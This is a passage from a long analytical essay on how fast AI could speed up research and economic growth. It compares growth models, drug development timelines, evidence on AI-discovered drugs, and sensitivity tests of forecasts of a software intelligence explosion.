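If AI's productivity is unlimited, this becomes 1/(1 − a)². The square appears because researchers can also move the money they save to the tasks that AI can't do. In one of Jones's examples, a third of spending goes on machines and the rest on people. Progress becomes 225 times faster if AI is infinitely productive at all the machines' tasks and 90% of the human ones, but four times faster if it takes over only 25% of the human ones.

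Mathematics is an example of a digital field, and Duraisamy guesses that AI can address 90% of the work in it. Drug development is an example of an experimental field. In *Drug Development*, a study for the US government, Sertkaya and Berger (2024) estimate that work before human trials accounts for 40% of the expected cost of a new drug, including failures and the cost of tying up money for years. The comparison here assumes that AI takes over all of this work, which is generous because much of it is laboratory and animal work.

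| AI's productivity at the tasks it takes over | Mathematics (90% of spending) | Drug development (40% of spending) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 6.8 times faster | 1.9 times faster |
| 100 times | 28 times | 2.4 times |
| Unlimited | 100 times | 2.8 times |

In drug development, AI that is 100 times as productive achieves almost as much as perfect AI would. Much larger gains require AI to speed up human trials. Jones reaches the same conclusion for research in general. At θ = −1, AI has to take over about half of all human research tasks before a tenfold acceleration is possible, however intelligent it is.

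The value of θ is uncertain. Jones cites estimates for hundreds of fields with a median of about −1, but they come from differences between the people on research teams, not between machines. At θ = −0.5, the limits in the bottom row rise to 1,000 and 4.6. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. This is a fair warning about narrow tools, though a general AI could take over many more of the surrounding tasks.

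The model is probably too optimistic about medicine in assuming that extra money speeds up whatever AI can't do. Money can pay for more hospitals to recruit patients, but it can't shorten a year of follow-up. For steps that take a fixed time, Amdahl's law is a better guide, and it allows a smaller overall speedup.

### A drug from idea to approval

The next table applies that reasoning to the average times for developing a new drug. An online textbook chapter, *Overview of Drug Development*, gives two to four years for discovery and one to three for preclinical work, the laboratory and animal tests that come before human trials. The table uses the midpoints of those ranges, and averages from Sertkaya and Berger for the other times.

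| Stage | Today | Instant discovery | Instant discovery and trials half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 36 months | 0 | 0 |
| Preclinical work | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Phase 1 (safety and dose) | 27.8 | 27.8 | 13.9 |
| Phase 2 (early evidence of benefit) | 34.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Phase 3 (large comparison) | 38.0 | 38.0 | 19.0 |
| Regulatory review | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Total | 14.7 years | 11.7 years | 7.5 years |

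Instant discovery makes the process only about 1.3 times as fast. Halving the length of the trials as well makes it about twice as fast. Companies often start one phase before the previous one ends. With the typical overlaps that Sertkaya and Berger report, the total falls to about 12 years today and about 9 with instant discovery. Other sources give similar figures for the time from Phase 1 to approval. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, cites an average of 10.5 years. For drugs approved from 2020 to 2024, IQVIA reports medians of 7.6 years for infectious diseases and 9.2 for immunology.

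Amodei thinks a drug could take about one year from start to finish. Even if discovery were instant, the remaining stages would have to become almost 12 times faster. He argues mainly that trials are slow because most drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect a small benefit. He is partly right, because the number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients, which shortens recruitment but not the time each patient spends on treatment.

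He also points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months. But Covid was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Researchers testing a drug for a slow disease can't count on getting enough data that quickly.

AI could also reduce failures. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that only 8.5% of drug candidates that enter preclinical work reach the market, and only 36% of those that enter Phase 2 go on to Phase 3. If AI doubled the Phase 2 rate, the same number of candidates would produce twice as many drugs, but each drug would take just as long to reach the market.

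The difference between the number of drugs and the wait for each one matters for Amodei's forecast. If companies started testing ten times as many good candidates today, they could have ten times as many approvals in about a decade. But if researchers need the results from one drug to design the next, the wait limits how often they can learn. In ten years, they could complete ten rounds if each took one year, but only one if each took seven and a half years.

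### Limits of biology, equipment and rules

Some research is slow because it has to wait for living things to grow or age. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and animal experiments can take months. Some mouse studies of disease give no meaningful results until the animals have aged, as Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Anti-ageing drugs are the extreme case, because their benefits could take decades to appear.

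Amodei hopes that researchers will find biomarkers, early measurements that predict later health, so that they don't have to wait for the outcome. But researchers first have to establish that a biomarker predicts the outcome, including in people who take the new drug. Old medical records could help establish this for people who haven't taken the drug, but they contain no information about how a new kind of drug affects the relationship between the biomarker and the outcome.

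Equipment is easier to add. Laboratories wait for specialised instruments and queue for shared ones, and more money or better robots would shorten both delays. Large facilities take longer to build. Particle physicists already have many theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

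Of the limits on how fast research can go, rules can in principle change fastest. Blekhman reports that scientists typically wait 12 to 18 months for a grant, and often many months more for permission to work with patients, animals or protected data. Regulators can move faster when they choose to. According to RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, the review of a new cancer drug takes 0.8 years on average, compared with 1.4 years for other drugs.

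Removing the final review would save only 16 months of the 14.7 years in the table. Regulation has a larger effect on the trials, since regulators decide how much evidence a company must collect. Not all of the trial time is wasted, because shorter trials with weaker evidence would let more useless or harmful drugs through.

### Automated laboratories

AI has already shortened the thinking part of some biomedical research. Blekhman discusses two systems described in *Nature*: Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind and Robin from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Both did in hours the reading, hypothesis-building and data analysis that usually take a team weeks or months. Robin also found a possible drug for the dry form of macular degeneration, an eye disease that often leads to blindness in older people. FutureHouse's newer system, Kosmos, supposedly does six months of research in a day, but that figure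 comes from early users' estimates.

Blekhman replies that these tasks rarely set the pace, since reading and forming hypotheses might take up only 5% of a project.

A San Francisco startup called Capable is working on the other 95%. It says its laboratory can get from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the platform's six parts designs drugs, and the others include rapid chemical synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice. Capable built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance, and kept veterinarians on standby. It is now hiring engineers to connect robotic arms and liquid-handling machines.

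Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speed-up came from reorganising the laboratory, not from AI. That is a good reason to doubt that smarter models alone would be enough. But it should also encourage optimists, because much of the usual delay was evidently waiting, which a determined company could remove without any new biology. A fast laboratory is also much more useful when an AI can read the day's results and design the next experiment overnight.

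The 24-hour figure is Capable's own and covers one early part of drug development. A day is long enough to see how a compound acts on cells, or how much of it reaches a mouse's blood, but not to see whether it slows a disease that takes months to develop. Even if discovery and preclinical work were instantaneous, the timeline in the table would still be 9.7 years.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

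No drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. But its inventors found the compound in 2020 with physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and their head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

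Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for lung scarring, has a better claim, because AI chose both its target protein and the molecule. In an early trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Phase 3 began in September 2026, and Insilico expects the main results 37 months later, in October 2029. That is almost exactly the average length of Phase 3 in the table. An asthma drug that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI is also likely to take about three years from its first Phase 3 patient to its main results. AI may have helped to find these drugs, but it hasn't noticeably shortened their last and longest trials.

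It is too early to expect many approvals of AI-discovered drugs, because on the average timeline a drug that AI discovered instantly in 2020 would reach patients around 2032. Results from earlier phases are more informative, but mixed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI drugs tend to do better than others in Phase 1 but may lose that advantage later. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug failed to get beyond an early trial.

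A review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". Primack and Rychlewski (2026) explain in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that AI has become good at finding drug candidates, but these have trouble in Phase 2 like any others. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a drug is safe, while Phase 2 shows whether the company understood the disease. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor they interviewed, fears that AI will mainly speed up statistics and paperwork rather than the enrollment of patients at hundreds of sites.

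These results come from AI systems of several years ago, so they are poor evidence about what a much more capable system could discover. They are better evidence about how long clinical trials take, since even very promising drugs took as long as usual to test.

### More papers without more progress

Mathematics has none of these delays. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof, find a gap in it and try again on the same day, without a laboratory or patients. If intelligence has high returns in any field, it should have them in mathematics. But some scientists doubt that even a very large number of correct results would count as progress.

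*Could AI slow science?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a "production-progress paradox". The number of scientific papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures it considers, progress stayed constant or slowed. In one survey, scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1980s to be about as important as those from the 1910s, although far more people were doing research by the 1980s.

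One explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers. When a field publishes too much, its members focus on work that is already famous and overlook new ideas. Universities also reward researchers for publishing often, which discourages risky projects. If these are the main causes, AI that makes papers easier to write would make the problem worse. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

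They give two more reasons for concern. AI can spread errors, and they found that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected over 600 papers in 30 fields even before generative AI. AI can also make good predictions without explaining anything. One model trained on 10 million planetary orbits predicted orbits very well but did not learn the law of gravity. Astronomers once had a similar problem, when they kept improving an Earth-centred model that predicted the planets' positions accurately but was wrong.

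One example from mathematics is the late William Thurston, who proved so many theorems about foliations that other mathematicians left the field. His proofs were hard to follow, and there seemed to be little credit left to earn. Thurston thought progress in neighbouring areas suffered as a result. AI could have the same effect on a much larger scale if people stop learning from the problems it solves. The loss of understanding would matter less in medicine, where a patient can benefit from a drug that nobody fully understands.

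The evidence for the paradox has weaknesses, some of which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. One citation-based measure of "disruptive" research doesn't count AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures. Progress per paper has clearly fallen, but it is less clear that total progress has. Ideas may also have become harder to find, as the growth models assume. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains only part of the slowdown, because new fields keep opening up.

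Another objection, from a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that the essay is about AI like the language models of July 2025, while Amodei is writing about something far more capable. AI that could read every paper wouldn't share human limits on attention. Until such AI exists, the number of AI-written papers is no better a measure of scientific progress than lines of code are of AI progress.

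### Ways around slow experiments

Forethought's first reply to the problem of slow experiments is simulation. Forethought estimates that AlphaFold predicted as many protein structures in one year as laboratories could have determined in 80. AlphaFold is the best example of a computer replacing physical work, but its success has been hard to repeat. An essay in the Timmerman Report by researchers behind the *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* paper argues that the protein data was unusually well suited to AI, and that the data for most problems in drug development is much poorer. Jones adds that AlphaFold hasn't sped up drug design much, because a protein's structure is only one part of the problem.

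Researchers could also make discoveries from data they already have, as the history of CRISPR suggests. But Primack and Rychlewski report that much of the cellular data is too messy, and they quote the biotech writer Derek Lowe, who says nobody knows how to clean it up for AI or whether that is possible. Smarter AI might find a way, but it couldn't recover anything the original experiments didn't measure.

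Better-chosen experiments are a more promising route. A project that needs ten rounds of six-month animal studies takes five years, but an AI that needed only five rounds would finish in half the time. Forethought suggests devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Laboratories can already test whether AI is good at this. A commenter on Blekhman's article proposes that laboratories using systems like Robin also test a few of the ideas the AI ranked lower. If those succeed just as often, the AI's rankings aren't saving any experiments.

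Finally, companies could run many more trials at once, and AI would make this easier by supplying drug candidates and handling the administration. But they would soon need more volunteers. Sertkaya and Berger's averages imply that a successful drug needs about 2,100 people across its three trial phases, or about 5,300 per approved drug when failed candidates are included. Ten times as many approvals would therefore need roughly ten times as many volunteers, unless AI also made drugs that worked much better or failed less often.

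## Economic models and data: from faster research to faster growth

New drugs and better software raise GDP only when companies produce them and people buy them. Economists disagree widely about how much growth better AI would bring. Two well-known estimates use the same formula but differ by a factor of ten.

### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add only 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth comes from multiplying four numbers:

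productivity gain = tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of output

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also used this formula in 2024, but with higher inputs than Acemoglu's. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI (share of GDP) | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
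| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving on each | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of output | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

The share of exposed tasks makes the most difference. If Acemoglu had used 60% and kept his other inputs, he would have estimated a gain of 2%. The share worth automating makes the second-most difference, and labour's share is nearly the same in both papers.

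Neither estimate is close to double-digit growth, but the formula could hardly produce growth that fast. Even if AI did every task at no cost, Aghion and Bunel's version would give a gain of 57% over ten years, or 4.6% a year. The formula approximates the effects of fairly small changes, and it leaves out the extra machines that companies would build and the new ideas that AI might find.

### When machines replace labour

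Extra machines normally bring diminishing returns because people have to work with them. In a standard model where 40% of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 32%. If machines take over so many tasks that capital earns 90% of income, doubling them raises output by 87%. If machines do everything, doubling them doubles output, and the size of the workforce no longer limits growth.

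Moll and Imas accept this logic. They show that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth with ordinary-looking numbers. Their only objection is that the real economy won't meet the model's assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu add that automating many tasks within a short period would itself cause a burst of growth.

Once machines do all the work, the economy's growth rate is

s × q − δ

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, q is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. The US capital stock is worth roughly 3.5 years of output, so q is about 0.29. If a fully automated economy had the same q, reinvested a quarter of its output and lost 5% of its machines each year, it would grow by only 2% a year. To grow by 15%, it could reinvest half of its output in machines that produced their own cost every two and a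 half years. Full automation therefore allows very fast growth but doesn't guarantee it. The machines also have to be cheap compared with what they produce, and for growth to keep accelerating they have to keep getting cheaper or better.

### GATE: fast growth from partial automation

In Epoch AI's GATE model, economic growth becomes very fast long before full automation. On the model's default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, and exceeding 30% a year requires AI to do about 50 to 70% of tasks (Potlogea and Ho, *AI and explosive growth redux*, 2025). This is mainly because the AI workforce grows quickly as companies make more and better chips and improve algorithms.

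GATE allows for bottlenecks between tasks, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.61. At that value, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks has the same effect as making the whole workforce about 2.5 times as large. Growth of 20% a year amounts to about a 2.5-fold increase in five years, so AI would have to keep taking over new tasks for the growth to last.

Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by adding three assumptions: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

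The weakest part of GATE is its estimate of investment. It calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their jobs sooner would justify enormous spending. But the five largest cloud-computing companies are spending only a little over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Adding investor uncertainty and the lower return on research reduces GATE's figure to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why this is still far above actual spending.

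GATE also has no separate account of robotics or of the time firms take to adopt AI. These omissions could make its growth forecasts too high, though leaving out growth in total factor productivity could have the opposite effect. Potlogea and Ho themselves called its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model is more useful for showing what huge investment could lead to than for predicting when growth will speed up.

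### Weak links in the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) start from history and get a much slower acceleration. (Charles Jones also devised the idea-production equation.) They model the economy as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the tasks that improve most slowly, which they call weak links, hold back total output.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machine productivity has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the combined rate for human and general productivity. After 20 years, a 5-point gap makes the machine about 2.7 times as productive relative to the worker it replaced.

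They then calculated what would have happened if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving at their actual rates. Essentially all growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Although automation was this important, growth stayed steady because improvements on automated tasks were worth less and less without progress on the rest.

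Jones and Tonetti project that continued automation, including by AI, will raise output only 4% above what steady growth would produce by 2040, and 19% above it by 2060. Growth keeps accelerating for at least 75 years, and eventually reaches 5% a year or more in every case they consider. Output follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether a few tasks are never automated or all of them eventually are and growth becomes infinite.

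GATE produces 20% growth within a few years, while Jones and Tonetti's model produces a total gain of 4% by 2040. The models differ most in the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti base future automation on how it went in the past, while in GATE massive investment makes it happen within years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to the importance economists give to weak links, but GATE has weak links too. Jones and Tonetti set σ somewhat below 0.5. At 0.5, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks is equivalent to doubling the workforce, compared with multiplying it by 2.5 in GATE. That difference is much too small to explain the gap between the two models' results.

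Their measure of past automation is also unreliable, because they got it by asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines did in each industry at different dates. They call the paper "very preliminary" and warn that better data could change the results. Even perfect historical data couldn't show whether AI will automate tasks faster than tractors and computers did.

### What separates 2.4% growth from 15.4%

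Jones also worked on the paper behind Anthropic's three scenarios, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Its model uses a σ of 0.5 in every scenario, so the results differ only because of what AI can do, how widely people use it and how disruptive it is. The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
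|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
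| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The productivity effect is the product of three inputs: the tasks AI can affect, how often people use it, and the gain each time. (The paper measures the gain in logarithms, as 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80.) Each input is 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, so the combined effect is about 20 times as large. None of these differences is outlandish alone, which helps explain why well-informed people make such different forecasts.

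The extreme scenario also requires a 56% increase in capital. If capital is normally worth 3.5 years of output, that increase is worth about two years of GDP. The economy would have to add it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, so extra investment would average more than half of GDP each year. By comparison, the cloud companies' $1 trillion over two years is about 2% of US GDP a year. Korinek and colleagues assumed a generous supply of capital because computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and can be financed from all over the world. Under a much less generous assumption, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher than without AI, instead of 32%.

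Growth of 15.4% couldn't continue for long in this model. AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers, and by 2030 it already does almost half of the work in them. Growth would have to slow as the remaining cognitive work ran out, unless robots began to do physical work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they don't model robotics.

### Fast automation and continued spending

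The first of Moll and Imas's five assumptions behind double-digit growth is that automation is fast and covers the whole economy. AI adoption has been uneven so far. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, and Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used it in about 10% of the cases where it could have helped.

Automating a task also doesn't necessarily automate the job. Imas's *What will be scarce?* describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on two cases in which people kept working after software took over some of their tasks. When accounting software took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping, the remaining work became more specialised and better paid. Inventory systems took over the harder parts of warehouse work, so wages fell but employment grew.

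The best reply to concerns about slow adoption is that an AI able to do an entire job would be easier to adopt than earlier technology. It could use the company's existing software and email, and help reorganise the business around itself. GATE also suggests that growth doesn't require complete automation, although it leaves out adoption delays.

The second assumption is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. When σ is below 1, they tend to spend a smaller share of their money on it as it gets cheaper. Suppose half of all spending goes on automated goods, and these become 100 times cheaper relative to everything else. At σ = 0.5, people buy ten times as much of them relative to other goods, but their share of spending falls from 50% to 9%. If output of automated goods then grows by 30% a year and output of everything else by 2%, GDP grows by about 4.5% a year. It would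 have grown by 16% if the share had stayed at 50%.

Computers have followed this pattern. They are everywhere, yet AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* reports that US business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4% of GDP. Households spend far more on housing, transport and restaurant meals. People might also pay extra for work because a human did it. Velikov, in *What Will Be Scarce?*, summarises an experiment in which people no longer paid extra for exclusive art once AI was involved in making it.

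One reply is that this calculation keeps the list of products fixed. AI might create new things that people want enough to spend much of their income on, such as treatments that add healthy years to life. Robots could make some services that are scarce today plentiful. We can't infer from an experiment with art how many people would still choose a human nurse or builder if a machine did the job equally well for a hundredth of the price. Land and some raw materials would still be scarce, so this assumption is harder to defend than the first.

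### Who buys the output

Moll and Imas's third assumption is that someone buys the extra output and firms invest to produce it. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would be without AI, because labour gets a much smaller share of a larger economy. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, who usually spend a smaller fraction of their income than workers do.

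*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a BIS working paper (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), models how weak consumer demand could stop growth. In the model, automation moves income from workers to capital owners, who invest much of it in more AI. Productive capacity then grows faster than the consumer market. Firms expect too few future customers to make automating the next task profitable, so innovation stalls even though the technology could go further.

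The BIS annual report compares four outcomes from this framework. With business as usual, output grows by 2% a year. A limited productivity boost raises growth by a constant amount, and in the transformative case growth keeps accelerating. In the fourth case, the demand bottleneck, growth rises at first but later falls below its historical rate. The outcome depends partly on how much the profits from innovation rely on consumer spending, and the BIS acknowledges that nobody knows this yet.

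Weak demand doesn't always discourage automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how competing firms could automate too much. Suppose ten equal firms sell to the same workers. Replacing one worker saves a firm $30,000 but removes $40,000 of spending, a loss the ten firms share equally. That firm loses $4,000 of sales and comes out $26,000 ahead, while the other nine lose $36,000 between them. Each firm therefore has a reason to automate, even though all ten lose if they all do it.

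Governments and central banks could address both problems. In Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026), AI can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, but looser monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom. Governments could also tax some of the gains and give the money to people who would spend it. Korinek and colleagues calculate that even in their extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times what cognitive workers lose, and that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up the loss. They note that transfers this large in response to new technology have no precedent.

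In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works through several such models and concludes that growth would turn negative only under unrealistically extreme conditions. Weak demand could still keep growth near the bottom of current forecasts, but it does not appear to set a fixed limit, and much depends on how governments respond.

### Cyber incidents and automated research

The fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value. The BIS warns that frontier models make attacks cheaper and faster. But a single attack that permanently destroyed 5% of GDP would lower average growth over ten years by only about half a percentage point. Damage alone would stop double-digit growth only if attacks destroyed several percent of output every year and kept growing with the economy. AI can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses. The indirect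 effect may be more serious, since companies afraid of attacks might refuse to give AI agents access to important systems, which would slow automation.

Moll and Imas's last assumption is that AI will automate research and so cause explosive technological growth. Korinek and colleagues find a surprisingly small effect by 2030. In their model, research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so it rises only as fast as the economy. In the extreme scenario, the added spending would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but the gain takes decades and reaches only 0.6% by 2030.

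That result shouldn't reassure sceptics much. The model has no feedback from new ideas to better AI, and any gains from AI improving itself are already included in the assumed productivity gain on each task. Korinek and colleagues say the 0.6% is probably a lower bound. Davidson and colleagues include the feedback and find that it can produce explosive growth. A better objection is that automated research might mostly improve narrow capabilities, such as writing training code, which would do little for the rest of the economy.

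Double-digit growth also may not need this assumption. GATE has no growth in total factor productivity and still produces growth above 20%, because the AI workforce expands so quickly. Moll and Imas are right that several things have to go well at once, but fast automation and continued spending matter more than an explosion in research.

### Building robots, power plants and factories

If AI could do all cognitive work, the economy would still need physical capital to make things. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats physical capital as the next bottleneck on growth after human thought. The BIS already reports growing bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment, and backlogs of three to five years for the gas turbines used to export natural gas.

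Delays slow growth because new machines can't help to build others until they are finished. If each investment takes τ years to start producing, the growth rate g of a fully automated economy has to satisfy

g = s × q × e^(−gτ) − δ

The economy described earlier, which reinvests half its output, would grow by 15% a year with no delay. A one-year delay lowers this to about 13%, a three-year delay to 10% and a five-year delay to 8%. A delay reduces growth more in an economy that would otherwise grow faster, because today's output then pays for a smaller share of the machines needed by the time they are ready.

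AI could shorten these delays by designing factories that are quicker to build, or by running robots that work all night. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in the episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a discussion with Moorhouse, that AI would set off an "industrial explosion". The person who shared the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that this was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. The formula above has the same limitation, since nobody knows what q would be for robots that don't exist yet.

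### The economy so far

Building data centres can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive, but the imported equipment in them doesn't count towards GDP. If a company spends $100 million on a US data centre, including $70 million on imported equipment, the project directly adds only $30 million to US GDP. A stock market boom also raises GDP, because it makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend. In a briefing for the Economic Policy Institute, Bivens rejected the idea that only AI investment had kept the US out of recession, and thought the stock market was supporting spending more than AI investment was.

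Both effects come from spending on AI, and would occur for a while even if AI turned out to be useless. Faster long-run growth requires higher productivity, and the evidence on that is mixed. Studies of individual tasks often find time savings of 20 to 50%, according to the BIS, but estimates of productivity gains for the whole economy are below 1% a year. The BIS also found that US industries more exposed to AI had faster productivity growth between late 2024 and late 2025, partly because they hired fewer people. This suggests that AI may have raised productivity, but these industries could differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, and a year is a short time.

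The evidence on jobs is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Many studies find no clear fall in employment in occupations that use a lot of AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, compare such findings with a case in which every hour that AI saves reduces employment by an hour. Even in that case, if AI saved 2% of working hours in an occupation, employment would fall by only 2%, a drop that ordinary changes in hiring could easily hide.

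We should expect slow growth today in all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. They each start from the same estimate for mid-2026, in which AI can affect 14% of tasks and people use it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. The table uses the paper's formulas to estimate how much AI has raised total factor productivity by each date.

| | Mid-2026 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
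| Modest | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| Extreme | 0.4% | 2.7% | 14% |

The difference between the modest and extreme scenarios in mid-2026 is about 0.1%, far too small to detect in GDP statistics. Someone who thought the two equally likely before seeing this year's figures should still think so afterwards. Weak growth in 2028 would be much stronger evidence against the extreme scenario. (The data are already informative about the very fastest forecasts, such as GATE's 23% growth in 2027.)

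The investment boom shows that companies expect large profits, but it doesn't settle the question either. The BIS points out that investors in canals, railways and the early internet also backed real breakthroughs and still spent more than they could earn back. Data on the scenarios' inputs should help tell the scenarios apart earlier than GDP does. By the start of 2028, people would be doing about 2% of all work with AI in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one, and surveys of workers and firms could detect differences of that size.

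## Sensitivity tests: which assumptions move the forecasts most

In a sensitivity analysis, a forecaster changes a model's assumptions one at a time and sees how much the forecast moves. Some much-debated assumptions about AI progress have little effect, while a few obscure ones can move a forecast by decades.

### Variations on the 17-month example

The easiest forecast to test by hand is Chan and colleagues' example, in which AI does all AI research and progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months. It depends mainly on the gap between λ, the exponent for extra researchers, and β, the exponent for the rising difficulty of ideas. Each doubling of software quality takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. Adding up the doublings until the next would take a tenth as long as the first gives

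months to tenfold speed = 4.5 × 0.9 / (1 − 2^−(λ−β))

| Gap, λ − β | Months to tenfold speed | Software improvement needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 10-fold |
| 0.6 | 12 | 46-fold |
| 0.39 | 17 | 370-fold |
| 0.2 | 31 | 100,000-fold |
| 0.1 | 60 | 10 billion-fold |
| 0 or less | never | – |

Raising the gap by 0.2 from 0.39 shortens the wait by only five months. Lowering it by 0.2 adds 16 months, and lowering it by 0.4 prevents any acceleration. Even if the ratio λ/β stays at 1.4, a λ of only 0.5 would reduce the gap to 0.14 and lengthen the wait to 44 months.

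With a small gap, software also has to improve enormously to speed up progress, perhaps by more than is possible. The model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that returns to research get worse as software approaches its limits. With a gap of 0.1, software could easily reach those limits before progress became ten times faster.

The assumption that the first doubling takes 4.5 months matters less, because the total time changes only in proportion to it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the total is 29 months. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, the total is 14 months.

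Chan and colleagues' example leaves out any jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Forethought's model includes a jump of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. After an eightfold jump, progress has to become only 1.25 times faster to reach ten times its original speed, which takes two weeks with a gap of 0.39 and seven weeks with a gap of 0.1. After a twofold jump, reaching that speed takes 8 months with the larger gap and 27 months with the smaller one. So for a forecast like Aschenbrenner's, in which a decade of algorithmic progress happens in a year, the first jump could matter more than whether the acceleration sustains itself. The size of that jump depends heavily on how much a shortage of experimental compute slows researchers.

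### AI 2027 and its speed-ups

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a future in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the group, said in an interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but harder to learn from.

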